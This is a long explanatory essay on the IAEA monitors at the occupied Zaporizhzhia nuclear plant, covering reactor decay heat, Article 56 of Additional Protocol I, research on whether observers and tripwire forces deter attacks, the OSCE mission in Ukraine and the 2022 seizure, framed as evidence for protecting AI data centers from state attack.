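# The IAEA's five principles and its monitors at the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and what they suggest for protecting AI data centers

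## The plant, the agency and the law that protects nuclear sites in war

The Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant, the largest in Europe, stands on the southern bank of the Dnipro river in southeastern Ukraine. Russian troops seized it on 4 March 2022, in the second week of the full-scale invasion, and Russia has held it since. Ukraine's state company Energoatom remains the legal owner, but Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, runs the site. The plant lies on the front line, and Reuters reported in *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) that each side has routinely accused the other of military activity that endangers it.

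Since September 2022, a few experts at a time have lived at the plant in rotating teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that verifies nuclear material and advises on nuclear safety. Since May 2023 they have also reported on compliance with five principles that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, drew up to prevent an accident. The plant has produced no electricity for years, but it still needs electricity, and the danger is that it could lose its supply.

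### How a shut-down plant stays cool

Zaporizhzhia has six VVER-1000 reactors, a Soviet design in which water under high pressure carries heat away from the uranium fuel. At full power each reactor makes about 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat and turns roughly a third of it into electricity. Together they could supply 5.7 gigawatts of electricity, and in 2020 they met more than a fifth of Ukraine's demand. All six are now in cold shutdown, which means the nuclear chain reaction has stopped and the water around the fuel is below its boiling point.

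A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Splitting uranium leaves behind lighter atoms, many of them radioactive, and operators cannot stop their decay from warming the fuel. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011) puts this decay heat at 6 to 7 percent of full power immediately after shutdown, and points out that even 1 percent of a large reactor's output is 30 MW.

Pumps therefore have to keep moving water past the fuel and through heat exchangers, where a separate loop of water picks up the heat and carries it to outdoor ponds. Sprinklers there release the heat into the air. The pools that hold used fuel also need cooling, and fuel stays in them for up to five years before staff move it to dry storage casks. The Kakhovka reservoir supplied water to top up the ponds until the destruction of its dam emptied it in June 2023. The plant has since relied on 11 groundwater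 wells. Electric motors drive nearly all of this equipment.

The power for those motors should come from the external grid and is called off-site power. Before the war, four 750-kilovolt (kV) lines and one 330 kV line connected the plant to the grid. The war destroyed the three 750 kV lines that ran south. The fourth, Dniprovska, runs north across the old reservoir, and by November 2026 it and its substation were awaiting repair. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026), that left a single connection, the 330 kV line Ferosplavna-1. One line is enough to feed a shut-down plant, but it leaves no spare. The line also crosses the front, because the Russian-held plant draws its power from Ukraine's national grid, as The New Voice of Ukraine noted in *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine's power grid* (2026).

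When the last line fails, which had happened 28 times by early December 2026, the plant relies on its 19 emergency diesel generators. The most recent failure came at 05:28 on 25 November 2026. Four generators on standby started automatically. To save fuel, staff stopped two of them and turned off the site's heating in sub-zero weather. The IAEA estimated that the diesel in stock would run the remaining two for more than ten days. Repairs reconnected the plant at 20:22 on 5 December, almost eleven days after the failure, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). Backup generators are meant to supply power while the grid is repaired, and engineers do not expect them to run for that long. At Zaporizhzhia, repairs require a local ceasefire, a temporary halt to fighting around the damaged line that the IAEA has to negotiate with both armies.

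If the generators failed too, the pumps would stop and the water around the fuel would slowly warm. If nobody restored cooling, the water would eventually boil, and its level would fall until the tops of the fuel rods were surrounded by steam, which cools them poorly. The metal tubes around the fuel would overheat, react with the steam to produce hydrogen, and split. Eventually the fuel itself would melt and release radioactive material. This happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, after an earthquake cut the grid connection and a tsunami flooded the generators.

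### How much heat is left

The reactors at Fukushima had been running less than an hour before the generators drowned. Those at Zaporizhzhia have been off for four years or more, and that makes a very large difference. A standard approximation gives its size:

P/P₀ = 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the reactor's full thermal power, t is the time since shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running before shutdown, with both times in seconds. The first term in the bracket shrinks as the radioactive atoms decay, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The second term corrects for the reactor's limited running time, which limited how many of these atoms built up.

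The table is for a hypothetical 3,000 MW reactor whose fuel had been in use for two years. The last column shows how much already boiling water the heat could evaporate.

| Time since shutdown | Value of the bracket | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.19442 − 0.02754 = 0.16688 | 1.1% | 33 MW | 53 tonnes an hour |
| One month | 0.05215 − 0.02732 = 0.02483 | 0.16% | 4.9 MW | 8 tonnes an hour |
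| Four years | 0.02398 − 0.02211 = 0.00187 | 0.012% | 0.4 MW | 0.6 tonnes an hour |

The figures are rough, and the last row is the roughest. Course notes from Hokkaido University (2025), which call the expression the Borst–Wheeler formula, compare it with a detailed calculation that tracks some 1,300 kinds of fission product, and find a good match in the days after shutdown. Four years is a long way outside that range. By then the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either becomes a large error in the result. (Readers may also meet a similar expression under the names of Way and Wigner, though Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, could not find it in the papers usually cited for it.)

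Still, an error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion. A reactor at Zaporizhzhia now gives off about a ninetieth of the heat it gave off an hour after shutdown, so water that would have lasted two hours then would last about a week now. The time available before fuel damage has grown accordingly. What staff did in November 2026 supports this. On diesel power, they switched off the heat-removal pumps on all six reactors and ran only the pool pumps at Units 1 and 6. Coolant temperatures rose but stayed within normal limits, and the plan was to restart the heat-removal pumps occasionally to lower them, World Nuclear News reported.

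The plant is still dangerous. Radioactive iodine, which has a half-life of eight days, disappeared from the fuel long ago, but caesium-137, with a half-life of 30 years, has lost only about a tenth. A shell or bomb could also damage pools and pipes directly, and operators could then no longer count on the time that undisturbed water takes to warm. They would also lose that time if anyone restarted a reactor. Russia's nuclear regulator issued ten-year operating licences for Units 1 and 2 in December 2025 and February 2026, although Energoatom says no unit can run safely without the lost power lines and the reservoir.

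### What the IAEA may do

The agency in Vienna has two quite different jobs, and its authority in one does not carry over to the other.

One of the IAEA's jobs is verification. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must sign safeguards agreements, which give IAEA inspectors a binding right to count and measure nuclear material, install seals and cameras, and check that nobody has diverted fuel towards a bomb. Ukraine is one of these states, so inspectors had a legal right to visit Zaporizhzhia long before the war. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, which decides on any serious penalty.

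The agency's other job is safety and security, meaning protection against accidents and against sabotage or theft. It publishes standards and sends experts to governments that want them, but it has no general right of entry for this purpose and cannot order an operator to change anything. The monitors at Zaporizhzhia mostly do this second job, so they need consent from both Ukraine, whose plant it is, and Russia, whose soldiers control the gates.

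The agency also has no guards of its own. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Iran to Zaporizhzhia* (2026), an essay by the legal researcher Janakan Muthukumar, says that in a war the agency can monitor, assess, warn and assist. It cannot demilitarise a site or enforce a protected zone, so it has to rely on publicity and negotiation. In early 2026 Grossi reminded the IAEA's Board that secure off-site power is one of the seven conditions for wartime nuclear safety that the agency set out in 2022, and said that a team was visiting ten Ukrainian substations on which the nuclear plants depend. The team could inspect and describe the damage but could not prevent further strikes.

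### Article 56 and its exceptions

The law that forbids such strikes is older than the agency's wartime role and does not depend on it. The main rule is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war between states. The article covers dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, which hold back what the treaty calls "dangerous forces". Nobody may attack them, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release those forces and cause severe civilian losses. The ban also covers military targets at or near these structures if hitting them could have the same result.

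This is stricter than the ordinary law of targeting, under which a commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. Zeith and Giorgou (2022), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), stress in *Dangerous forces* that Article 56 involves no such weighing. An attack is prohibited if it *may* cause a severe release, and the attacker has to establish that it cannot. They list the condition of the safety systems and whether the plant has a secure off-site power supply among the facts an attacker must consider. A plant already running on diesel generators therefore has a stronger claim to protection than one in good condition. An attacker might argue that fuel that has cooled for four years can no longer cause severe losses, but would have to prove it.

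The protection has an exception because states could not agree in the 1970s on complete immunity for nuclear plants, according to another essay on Völkerrechtsblog. A plant loses its special protection if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support" of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Zeith and Giorgou read this test strictly. Occasional supply does not meet it, and neither does powering arms factories or feeding a general grid that an army also uses. Even when the support is regular, significant and direct, the attacker must first look for another way to end it, such as giving a warning with a deadline or cutting the lines further downstream. (Cutting lines would suit Zaporizhzhia badly, since the lines that once carried power out now bring it in.) If protection lapses, the rules on proportionality and precaution still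 apply, so the two lawyers find it hard to imagine a lawful attack that spreads radiation.

A plant that generates nothing cannot supply electricity to an army, so this part of the exception does not apply at Zaporizhzhia today. A parallel clause is still relevant, because it removes protection from military objectives at or near a plant on the same conditions, if an army uses them in regular, significant and direct support of its operations. What Russia keeps on the site, and how it uses it, therefore matters legally as well as practically. Parties must try not to place military objectives near a station, but they may station troops and weapons there solely to defend it, and only with arms suited to repelling an attack on it.

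The Protocol also urges the warring parties to make further agreements to protect such places, and its Article 60, on demilitarized zones, offers a model. The ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* sets demanding conditions for these zones: all combatants and mobile weapons must leave, nobody may use fixed military installations for hostile ends, and all activity linked to the military effort must stop. A zone exists only if the parties expressly agree to it, and a material breach by one side releases the other from the agreement.

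The Protocol binds both Russia and Ukraine. The Soviet Union ratified it on 29 September 1989 without reservations, and the treaty database of WIPO, a UN agency, lists Russia as a party on that basis. Ukraine, then a Soviet republic, ratified it on 25 January 1990. Both also accepted in advance the authority of a standing fact-finding commission. The International Review of the Red Cross printed Ukraine's declaration in *La Republique socialiste sovietique d'Ukraine ratifie les Protocoles*. Russia withdrew its acceptance in October 2019. In its *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration to Protocol Additional* (2019), the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the commission had never worked effectively, but affirmed that the Protocol remained valid for Russia. Russia is therefore still under the ban on attacking nuclear plants, but the commission now needs Russia's consent to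 investigate an alleged Russian breach.

The bigger weakness, to my reader's eye as to Muthukumar's, is what the article leaves out.

It covers only power stations, not research reactors, fuel plants, or the distant lines and substations that a station's cooling depends on. An army that cuts a line 50 kilometres away has not clearly attacked the plant. Muthukumar's Völkerrechtsblog essay proposes closing this gap by reading the general duty of precaution as a strong presumption against striking anything that feeds a high-risk plant's cooling, but this is not settled law. Customary law adds only a duty of "particular care" when attacking such installations, as *Works and Installations Containing Dangerous Forces (Rule 42)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) puts it. The other treaties on the subject do not apply to Ukraine. *Attacks on nuclear facilities* (2022), from the VCDNP, a disarmament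 research centre in Vienna, identifies one for Africa and one between India and Pakistan.

Some people who study competition over advanced AI fear that a state might bomb, sabotage or seize the data centers where a rival trains its most capable systems. Zaporizhzhia interests them as evidence on whether the presence of outsiders deters attackers. Unarmed international monitors have lived under fire for more than four years at the plant, which two states claim.

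## Before 2022: what earlier observer missions had shown about deterring attacks

The United Nations posted its first unarmed military observers in 1948, to monitor a truce in Palestine, and international organisations have sent many more since. These observers cannot stop a shell, so any protection they give must come from what an attacker expects to happen after the attack.

### How an unarmed observer could restrain an attacker

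The witness effect is the restraint an attacker shows for fear of being seen and blamed. It works only if the observer notices the attack, works out who carried it out, and says so in public. Others must then believe the observer and be willing to act, for instance by imposing sanctions or arming the victim. The attacker must also foresee all of this before firing.

The tripwire effect is restraint that comes from an attacker's fear of harming foreigners and provoking their governments. It depends on whether the attack is likely to hurt a monitor and whether the monitor's government would respond, not on what the monitor sees or publishes. It could therefore deter an attacker from shelling a building next to the monitors' quarters, but it would do little to prevent the cutting of a power line 50 kilometres away, which carries almost no risk of hurting them.

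A simple condition combines the two effects. The attacker holds back if:

(chance of being blamed × cost of blame) + (chance of harming foreigners × cost of harming them) > gain from the attack

Suppose an attacker gains 10 from an attack and loses 40 if blamed for it, and the tripwire term is zero because no foreigner is near the target. These figures and the chances of blame in the table are invented.

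| Situation | Chance of being blamed | Expected cost of blame | Gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.1 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 10 | Attack |
| Monitor who will not name the attacker | 0.2 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 10 | Attack |
| Monitor who will name the attacker | 0.6 | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 10 | No attack |

Only the monitor who names the attacker deters this attack, which is worth 10 to the attacker. The monitor who doesn't name the attacker still raises the attacker's expected loss to 8, because published details of the damage help other people guess who was responsible. That is enough to deter a smaller attack, one worth 5 or 7, which the attacker would have carried out with nobody watching.

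Deterrence depends on how much blame would harm the attacker as well as how likely blame is. If the attacker were already under heavy sanctions and had little left to lose, so that the harm from blame was 15 instead of 40, even the outspoken monitor would fail to deter the attack, since the expected harm would be 0.6 × 15 = 9. Monitors also add nothing when everyone will know the culprit anyway. An army that sends tanks across a border is almost certain to be blamed with or without witnesses, so witnesses can only deter attacks that the attacker hopes to deny.

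The condition also assumes an attacker who calculates. It does not cover a stray shell, or a local commander who ignores orders.

### What the studies of peacekeepers found

Most of the statistical evidence on outsiders in war zones concerns peacekeepers, most of whom carry weapons, but a few studies treat unarmed peacekeepers separately. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), by the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna, examines whether fighting resumed between the same parties in 115 cases where a civil war had stopped since 1944. It sorts missions into four types. Observer missions are small and unarmed, traditional missions add lightly armed troops, multidimensional missions add large civilian staffs who run elections or train police, and enforcement missions may impose peace by force.

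| Type of mission | Cases | War resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 31 | 42% |
| Observer | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Traditional | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| Multidimensional | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Enforcement | 13 | 6 | 46% |

The observer missions have the best record in the table, but there are only eight of them. If observers made no difference, and each of those eight cases had the same 42% risk of war resuming as the cases without peacekeepers, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance of two or fewer failures. Across all missions, war resumed in 39% of cases with peacekeepers, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 42% without them.

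Fortna regards these raw figures as misleading, mainly because the UN does not send missions at random. She found signs that it chose harder cases, which would make peacekeepers look less effective than they are. Peace tends to last when one side has won outright, and the UN rarely sent peacekeepers after such victories. Among post-Cold War conflicts that ended without a clear winner, fighting resumed in 8 of 16 cases without UN peacekeepers and in 8 of 23 with them. The raw comparison also treats a peace that collapses after 26 years the same as one that collapses within months. After using models that measure how long peace lasts and adjust for the difficulty of each case, Fortna concluded that peacekeeping makes an important contribution. Her companion paper on wars between states, *Interstate Peacekeeping*, reached a similar conclusion.

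Other researchers disagreed, even when they used the same data. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis found in 2000 that multidimensional missions clearly helped, observer missions probably did, and traditional ones did not. Amitabh Dubey then applied more sophisticated statistics to their dataset and found no significant effect from peacekeeping by third parties. Statistical controls can adjust only for differences between cases that researchers have measured. These findings are also hard to apply to Zaporizhzhia. An earlier study that Fortna cites found that the UN is less likely to intervene in countries with large government armies, so the record contains few missions that had to restrain a strong state.

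These studies also concern the period after a war, when both sides have stopped shooting. Evidence from wars still under way is less encouraging about observers. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, compared the monthly numbers of UN troops, police and observers in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008 with the number of civilians whom armed groups deliberately killed. More troops and more police were associated with fewer killings, and the effect was large where the UN had sent several thousand troops and several hundred police. However, Chae's review of this literature, *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*, reports that the 2013 analysis associated more observers with more civilian deaths.

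Observers could make things worse in two ways. Fighters may take an unarmed mission as a sign that the UN is not prepared to do more. Or they may expect stronger forces to follow and hurry to improve their position first. In that second case, in terms of the condition above, a monitor's arrival can increase the gain from attacking now. But the observers might not be causing the pattern. They are cheap and quick to deploy, and if the UN tends to send them where violence is already rising, deaths will rise after they arrive even if they save lives.

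The same three researchers then studied deaths in battle. *Beyond Keeping Peace* (Hultman, Kathman and Shannon 2014) covered all of Africa's civil wars from 1992 to 2011 and found that more armed troops were associated with fewer battlefield deaths, but more police or observers were not. According to their summary for a general audience, *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, fighting between a government and a rebel group caused an average of almost 22 combat deaths a month with no peacekeeping troops and about six with 10,000. The researchers attribute this to where troops stand and what they do, since it is usually soldiers who separate the two sides at the front, and observers have no way to do that.

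Matthew Kocher re-examined the 2013 data and found little evidence that peacekeepers had affected violence against civilians. Killings typically declined before the peacekeepers arrived. Chae rejects this objection because the original authors' results held when their model included the date the Security Council approved each mission. That reply seems only partly successful. It accounts for fighters who restrain themselves once they know a mission is coming, but a war may also calm down for reasons that make it easier for the Council to agree on a mission.

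Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek found a better way around the problem, using the presidency of the UN Security Council. The presidency rotates monthly on a fixed schedule and gives the holder a little extra influence over where peacekeepers go. Because the schedule is unrelated to how any particular war is going, it works a little like a lottery. In *Peacekeeping Work*, a column on this research, Ratner treats it as settled among scholars that peacekeepers reduce violence against civilians. But Chae reports that Carnegie and Mikulaschek found a larger reduction in killings by rebels than in killings by governments. Hanne Fjelde and two colleagues found the same when they compared districts within countries. Peacekeepers need the host government's permission to move around, so a government can keep them away from places it does not want them to see. Fjelde's team suggested that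 international shaming might work better on governments than local patrols do. That would be an example of the witness effect, but their data did not test it.

A study of Darfur, in western Sudan, gives the witness effect some indirect support. The study, which its author outlines in *Force vs. Legitimacy* in Political Violence at a Glance, divided the region into a grid and compared how killings changed in squares that received peacekeepers and in squares that did not. The presence of peacekeepers reduced killings nearby, but greater military strength did not reduce them further. That is roughly what one would expect if being watched deterred attackers more than being outgunned did. Still, the peacekeepers in Darfur were armed, and the effect of even lightly armed soldiers may differ a great deal from that of a few unarmed civilian observers.

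### Small forces as tripwires

The idea of the tripwire comes from the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling asked what the small Western garrison in Berlin could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he answered. He thought this was enough to deter an attack, because no American president could have ignored their deaths.

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast dispute this in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, as well as a South Korean army of 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained, and American officials privately called the reduced force a "trip-wire". Stalin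 approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over within days, and it began in June.

The United States did intervene, so the attackers were wrong to think they could win before American intervention made any difference. But deterrence depends on what the attacker believes beforehand. Stalin seems to have taken the possibility of intervention seriously, since he kept insisting on speed and secrecy. A few hundred soldiers could not slow the attack, however. Reiter and Poast call the quick seizure he hoped for a *fait accompli*. If an attacker can finish before anyone reacts, and then hold a stronger position, the prospect of angering a foreign government may not be enough to deter them.

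Stalin may instead have come to doubt America's will to fight after Secretary of State Dean Acheson gave a speech in January 1950 that seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen". Their reading is plausible, but more than the troop numbers changed between the two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the communists won China's civil war that autumn. Their other main case, Belgium in 1914, is a counterfactual. Britain had no troops there, and they argue that a large British force would have deterred Germany while a token one would not.

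Soviet and East German archives show no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency. This weakens Schelling's argument about the garrison there, which may have had no attack to deter. The same problem affects every claim that a monitor protected a site when the only evidence is that nobody attacked it.

Reiter and Poast list several occasions when the deaths of American service members did not lead the public to demand action. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in the autumn of 1941 and killed 126 men, but President Roosevelt did not retaliate. After the deaths of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States withdrew its forces.

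Survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a hypothetical crisis, have produced mixed results. Michael Tomz told some American respondents that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting, and they disapproved more strongly of a president who had threatened to act and then did nothing. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain. But in both experiments, the leader had already made a threat. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested tripwires more directly by describing troops stationed abroad in advance, across a range of conflicts. In Reiter and Poast's summary, they found tripwire effects "to be contextually restricted, substantively limited, or non-existent".

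Random assignment avoids the selection problem found in the peacekeeping studies, because respondents do not choose which version they read. But it cannot show how people would react to real deaths, or how a foreign general would expect them to react.

Some researchers remain more hopeful about small forces. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a dissertation at the University of Chicago, argues that nationalist feeling at home would force a government to respond to an attack on even a small deployment. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) used data since the Second World War and found that deterrence held better when a larger share of American military capabilities was on an ally's own territory, and failed more often when the forces were nearby but outside it. Presence on the ally's territory therefore seems to convey something beyond proximity. But forces there can also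 fight, so this finding cannot separate the tripwire effect from ordinary military strength.

An international monitor is a weaker tripwire than any of these soldiers. Schelling's argument relied on a single government having its reputation at stake, but a monitoring team usually comes from several countries, none of which has promised to go to war over its members.

### The OSCE's monitors in Ukraine

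The closest precedent for the mission at Zaporizhzhia was the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine, which the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) created on 21 March 2014, days after Russia annexed Crimea. All 57 OSCE states, including Russia and Ukraine, had to agree, so Russia could veto the mission's mandate and every renewal.

The mission was civilian and unarmed. It began with 100 monitors, and in 2015 the OSCE raised the ceiling to 1,000. In its later years it had roughly 700 international monitors from more than 40 countries, as well as several hundred Ukrainian staff. Its mandate was to gather information on the security situation, establish the facts about incidents, and help the parties talk to each other. After the Minsk ceasefire agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, it also watched the front in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian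 troops faced forces that Russia armed and backed. Monitors patrolled by vehicle, flew drones and installed cameras, and the mission published its findings almost every day.

The mission counted each explosion or burst of fire as a violation, and recorded about 400,000 in 2017. By 2021 the annual total had fallen to about 94,000. Most of that decline followed a new agreement between the parties in July 2020, while the number of monitors stayed roughly the same. So political decisions, rather than the monitors, seem to have determined how much the two sides fired, though the counts are imperfect because a mission with more cameras records more shooting. Fighting also tended to pick up in the evening, after the patrols had returned to base. This may mean that the monitors inhibited shooting when they were present, or that the shooting merely moved to another hour.

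Access was a constant problem. Armed men turned patrols back at checkpoints, and people on the ground jammed the mission's drones or shot at them. Most restrictions occurred in areas outside Ukrainian government control. Those areas included about 400 kilometres of the border with Russia, where the monitors might have seen who was supplying the war, but they could visit it only occasionally and under supervision. In August 2018 one of the mission's drones did film convoys of lorries crossing at night on a dirt track with no border post.

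The mission normally did not say who had broken the ceasefire. A typical entry in its reports gave the time, the type of weapon, and the direction and distance of the sound. When monitors examined craters, they reported the direction from which the shells had come. Readers with a map could often work out who had probably fired, but either side could dispute that conclusion. The IAEA later adopted a similar policy of not naming attackers at Zaporizhzhia.

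The monitors once came very close to naming the culprit. On 24 January 2015 rockets hit a residential district of the port city of Mariupol and killed about 30 people. Monitors analysed the craters the same day and reported that the rockets had come from two places to the east and north-east, both controlled by the "Donetsk People's Republic", the Russian-backed authority in the region. This clear public finding led to blame and penalties, with European Union foreign ministers agreeing within a week to extend sanctions. The wider offensive continued, and Russian-backed forces took the town of Debaltseve three weeks later. It is impossible to know whether the response prevented a second attack on Mariupol's housing.

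A few incidents during the mission also tested the tripwire effect on a small scale. In May 2014 armed groups in the east seized two teams of monitors, eight people in all, and held them for about a month. On 23 April 2017 a mission vehicle hit a mine in the Luhansk region. The explosion killed Joseph Stone, an American paramedic, and injured two monitors. The OSCE asked the standing fact-finding commission under Additional Protocol I to lead an investigation. The investigators concluded that whoever laid the mine had broken the law of war by putting it on a road that civilians used, but that the OSCE had not been the target. No government retaliated. The mission responded by keeping its patrols to paved roads, so the monitors saw less than before. Because Stone's death was apparently unintended, the lack of retaliation is little evidence of how Washington would have treated a deliberate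 killing.

The largest test came in February 2022. As Russian troops gathered at the border, the United States, Britain and several other countries told their citizens in the OSCE mission to leave. That was a reasonable way to protect them, but it shows a weakness in using civilians as a tripwire. Their governments are likely to remove them when an attack seems close, which is when their presence would matter. Russia invaded on 24 February, so openly that no monitors were needed to identify the attacker, and the OSCE evacuated the remaining international staff.

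The Ukrainian staff were more exposed. Shelling in Kharkiv killed one of them, Maryna Fenina, on 1 March. In April the Russian-backed authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk detained others, and a court in Luhansk later sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison for treason over their work for the mission. Russia refused to extend the mission's mandate again, and it expired on 31 March 2022. By then Russian troops had held the Zaporizhzhia plant for almost four weeks.

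## March 2022 to April 2023: the seizure, the monitors' arrival and the protection zone that failed

Russian forces took the disused nuclear plant at Chornobyl on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion, and held it for five weeks. Zaporizhzhia was a greater danger because it was still generating power. Shortly before 11:30 p.m. on 3 March, someone began streaming the plant's security cameras on YouTube. The stream showed about ten Russian armoured vehicles and two tanks coming slowly up the service road with spotlights on.

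### The attack

For NPR's *Video analysis reveals Russian attack on Ukrainian nuclear plant veered near disaster* (2022), journalists and outside analysts reviewed more than four hours of this footage. About an hour and 20 minutes after the stream began, a Ukrainian missile disabled one of the tanks, and a roughly two-hour firefight followed. Russian troops shot mainly at the training centre and the main administrative building, but also fired heavy weapons towards the reactor buildings. A video from inside the plant shows what may be a Russian shell within about 75 metres of the Unit 2 reactor building. The fighting damaged two of the plant's four main power lines. Russian troops apparently turned back fire engines that came to the burning training centre.

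NPR judged the attack far more dangerous than the IAEA had first suggested. On 4 March Grossi had described a single projectile hitting a training building, but he had nobody at the plant and was relying on Ukraine's nuclear regulator. Rani Franovich, a former inspector with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, called NPR's coverage sensational in *Take a Deep Breath*. NPR's own experts agreed that the thick containment around the reactors would withstand a great deal. They worried more about the backup generators, outdoor pipes and electrical yards, which are much less protected. Losing that equipment can lead to fuel damage within hours in a reactor that has just been running.

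Russia and Ukraine gave the UN Security Council incompatible accounts the same day, according to the United Nations' *Fighting at Ukraine Nuclear Power Site Irresponsible, against Geneva Conventions*. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that Russian troops had guarded the plant by agreement since 28 February, and that Ukrainian saboteurs had fired on a patrol from the training centre and set the building alight as they left. Ukraine's ambassador called the attack nuclear terrorism. The footage shows an armoured column fighting its way in, which fits poorly with Russia's account. The cameras did not stop the attack. Russia had invaded openly and was already facing sanctions, so more evidence against it probably did it little further harm.

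### The seven pillars

Grossi had presented seven conditions for nuclear safety in wartime to the IAEA's Board of Governors on 2 March, the day before the attack. The IAEA (2022) calls them the seven pillars. In short:

1. Reactors, fuel pools and waste stores stay physically intact.
2. All safety and security equipment works at all times.
3. Staff can do their jobs and make decisions without undue pressure.
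4. The site has a secure power supply from the grid.
5. Supplies and transport can reach the site without interruption.
6. Radiation monitoring and emergency preparations work.
7. The plant can communicate reliably with its regulator and others.

The pillars add no requirements to existing IAEA standards. Grossi's staff selected from those standards the conditions that war was most likely to damage. An inspector can use the pillars as a checklist, marking each condition at a plant as met or broken. But they describe a safe plant, not what an army must do or avoid. For example, they require secure off-site power but don't specify where a commander may put his guns. An inspector who finds a condition broken also can't tell from the list who broke it.

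### Six months of argument about a visit

On 4 March Grossi offered to travel to Ukraine to get commitments from both sides. A week later he had met officials from both countries but still had no agreement. He visited Chornobyl in April, after the Russians had left, and pressed from then on to get a team into Zaporizhzhia, partly so the agency could verify the nuclear material there. Inspectors have to check the material at each reactor at least every 14 months, and by mid-July that check was overdue at two of the six reactors.

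Ukrainian officials disagreed, at least in public, about whether the IAEA should visit the plant. In May the country's nuclear regulator wanted any visit postponed until Ukraine had recovered the site (World Nuclear News, *Ukraine says any IAEA visit to occupied Zaporizhzhia ‘unacceptable’*, 2022). When Grossi wrote on Twitter in June that Ukraine had requested a mission, Energoatom accused him of lying (AFP, *Ukraine opposes IAEA visit to Russian-occupied nuclear plant*, 2022). Grossi stood by his statement, telling the Board that the request had come from the government "at the highest levels" and that the visit was an obligation for both Ukraine and the agency (World Nuclear News, *Grossi says Zaporizhzhia mission ‘an obligation’ for Ukraine and IAEA*, 2022).

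Energoatom's main objection was that a visit would "legitimise the occupation" in the eyes of the world, World Nuclear News reported. This fear was reasonable, because photographs of Rosatom managers showing the IAEA's head around would have suggested that Russia had a right to run the plant. The company also believed that Russian officials were already holding meetings to prepare for Grossi's arrival, according to CIVIL Today's *Energoatom* (2022). Grossi described Ukraine as "understandably" reluctant, NucNet reported.

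Russia wanted to host the visit. Its Foreign Ministry said that it had agreed the route and schedule with senior IAEA officials by 3 June, according to Interfax's *Moscow confirms readiness to assist in IAEA mission to Zaporizhzhya NPP* (2022). Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, then accused the UN Secretariat of blocking the trip at the last moment, TASS reported. A UN spokesman replied that the Secretariat had no authority to block IAEA activities and could support a mission from Kyiv if Russia and Ukraine both agreed.

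The choice of route became a dispute about sovereignty. A Russian diplomat, Igor Vishnevetsky, called a journey through Kyiv and across the front line "a huge risk", according to TASS's *IAEA delegation's trip to Zaporozhye NPP across front line is dangerous*. Crossing the front was dangerous, but a route that avoided it would have had to run through Russia or land it occupied. If Ukraine had accepted such a route, it would have let foreign officials enter its territory with Russia's permission.

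### The shelling of August 2022

The deadlock ended after shells began to hit the plant regularly. On 5 August explosions in the electrical yard triggered one reactor's emergency protection and started its diesel generators. The next day shelling injured a worker near the dry storage site for spent fuel. Shelling on 14 August destroyed transformers and connectors for two of the main power lines, and on 25 August the plant lost its last working 750 kV line at least twice, which disconnected both running reactors from the grid. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022) lists shelling of the site or its electrical equipment on about ten days that month, mostly based on Ukrainian reports.

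Russia asked for Security Council meetings on 11 and 23 August and blamed Ukraine at both. Nebenzia named a Ukrainian artillery brigade and said it made no sense for Russia to shell a plant that its own troops were guarding. Ukraine's ambassador replied that nobody could imagine Ukraine risking a nuclear catastrophe on its own territory. Both arguments were about motive, and neither could settle who was responsible. The United Nations' *Situation at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant ‘Very Alarming’* reports that Grossi told the first meeting that the two governments' statements were often contradictory, and that he could not check important facts without people at the plant. The United Nations recorded that Gabon's ambassador asked at the second meeting for an independent investigation to establish responsibility, but the Council never ordered one.

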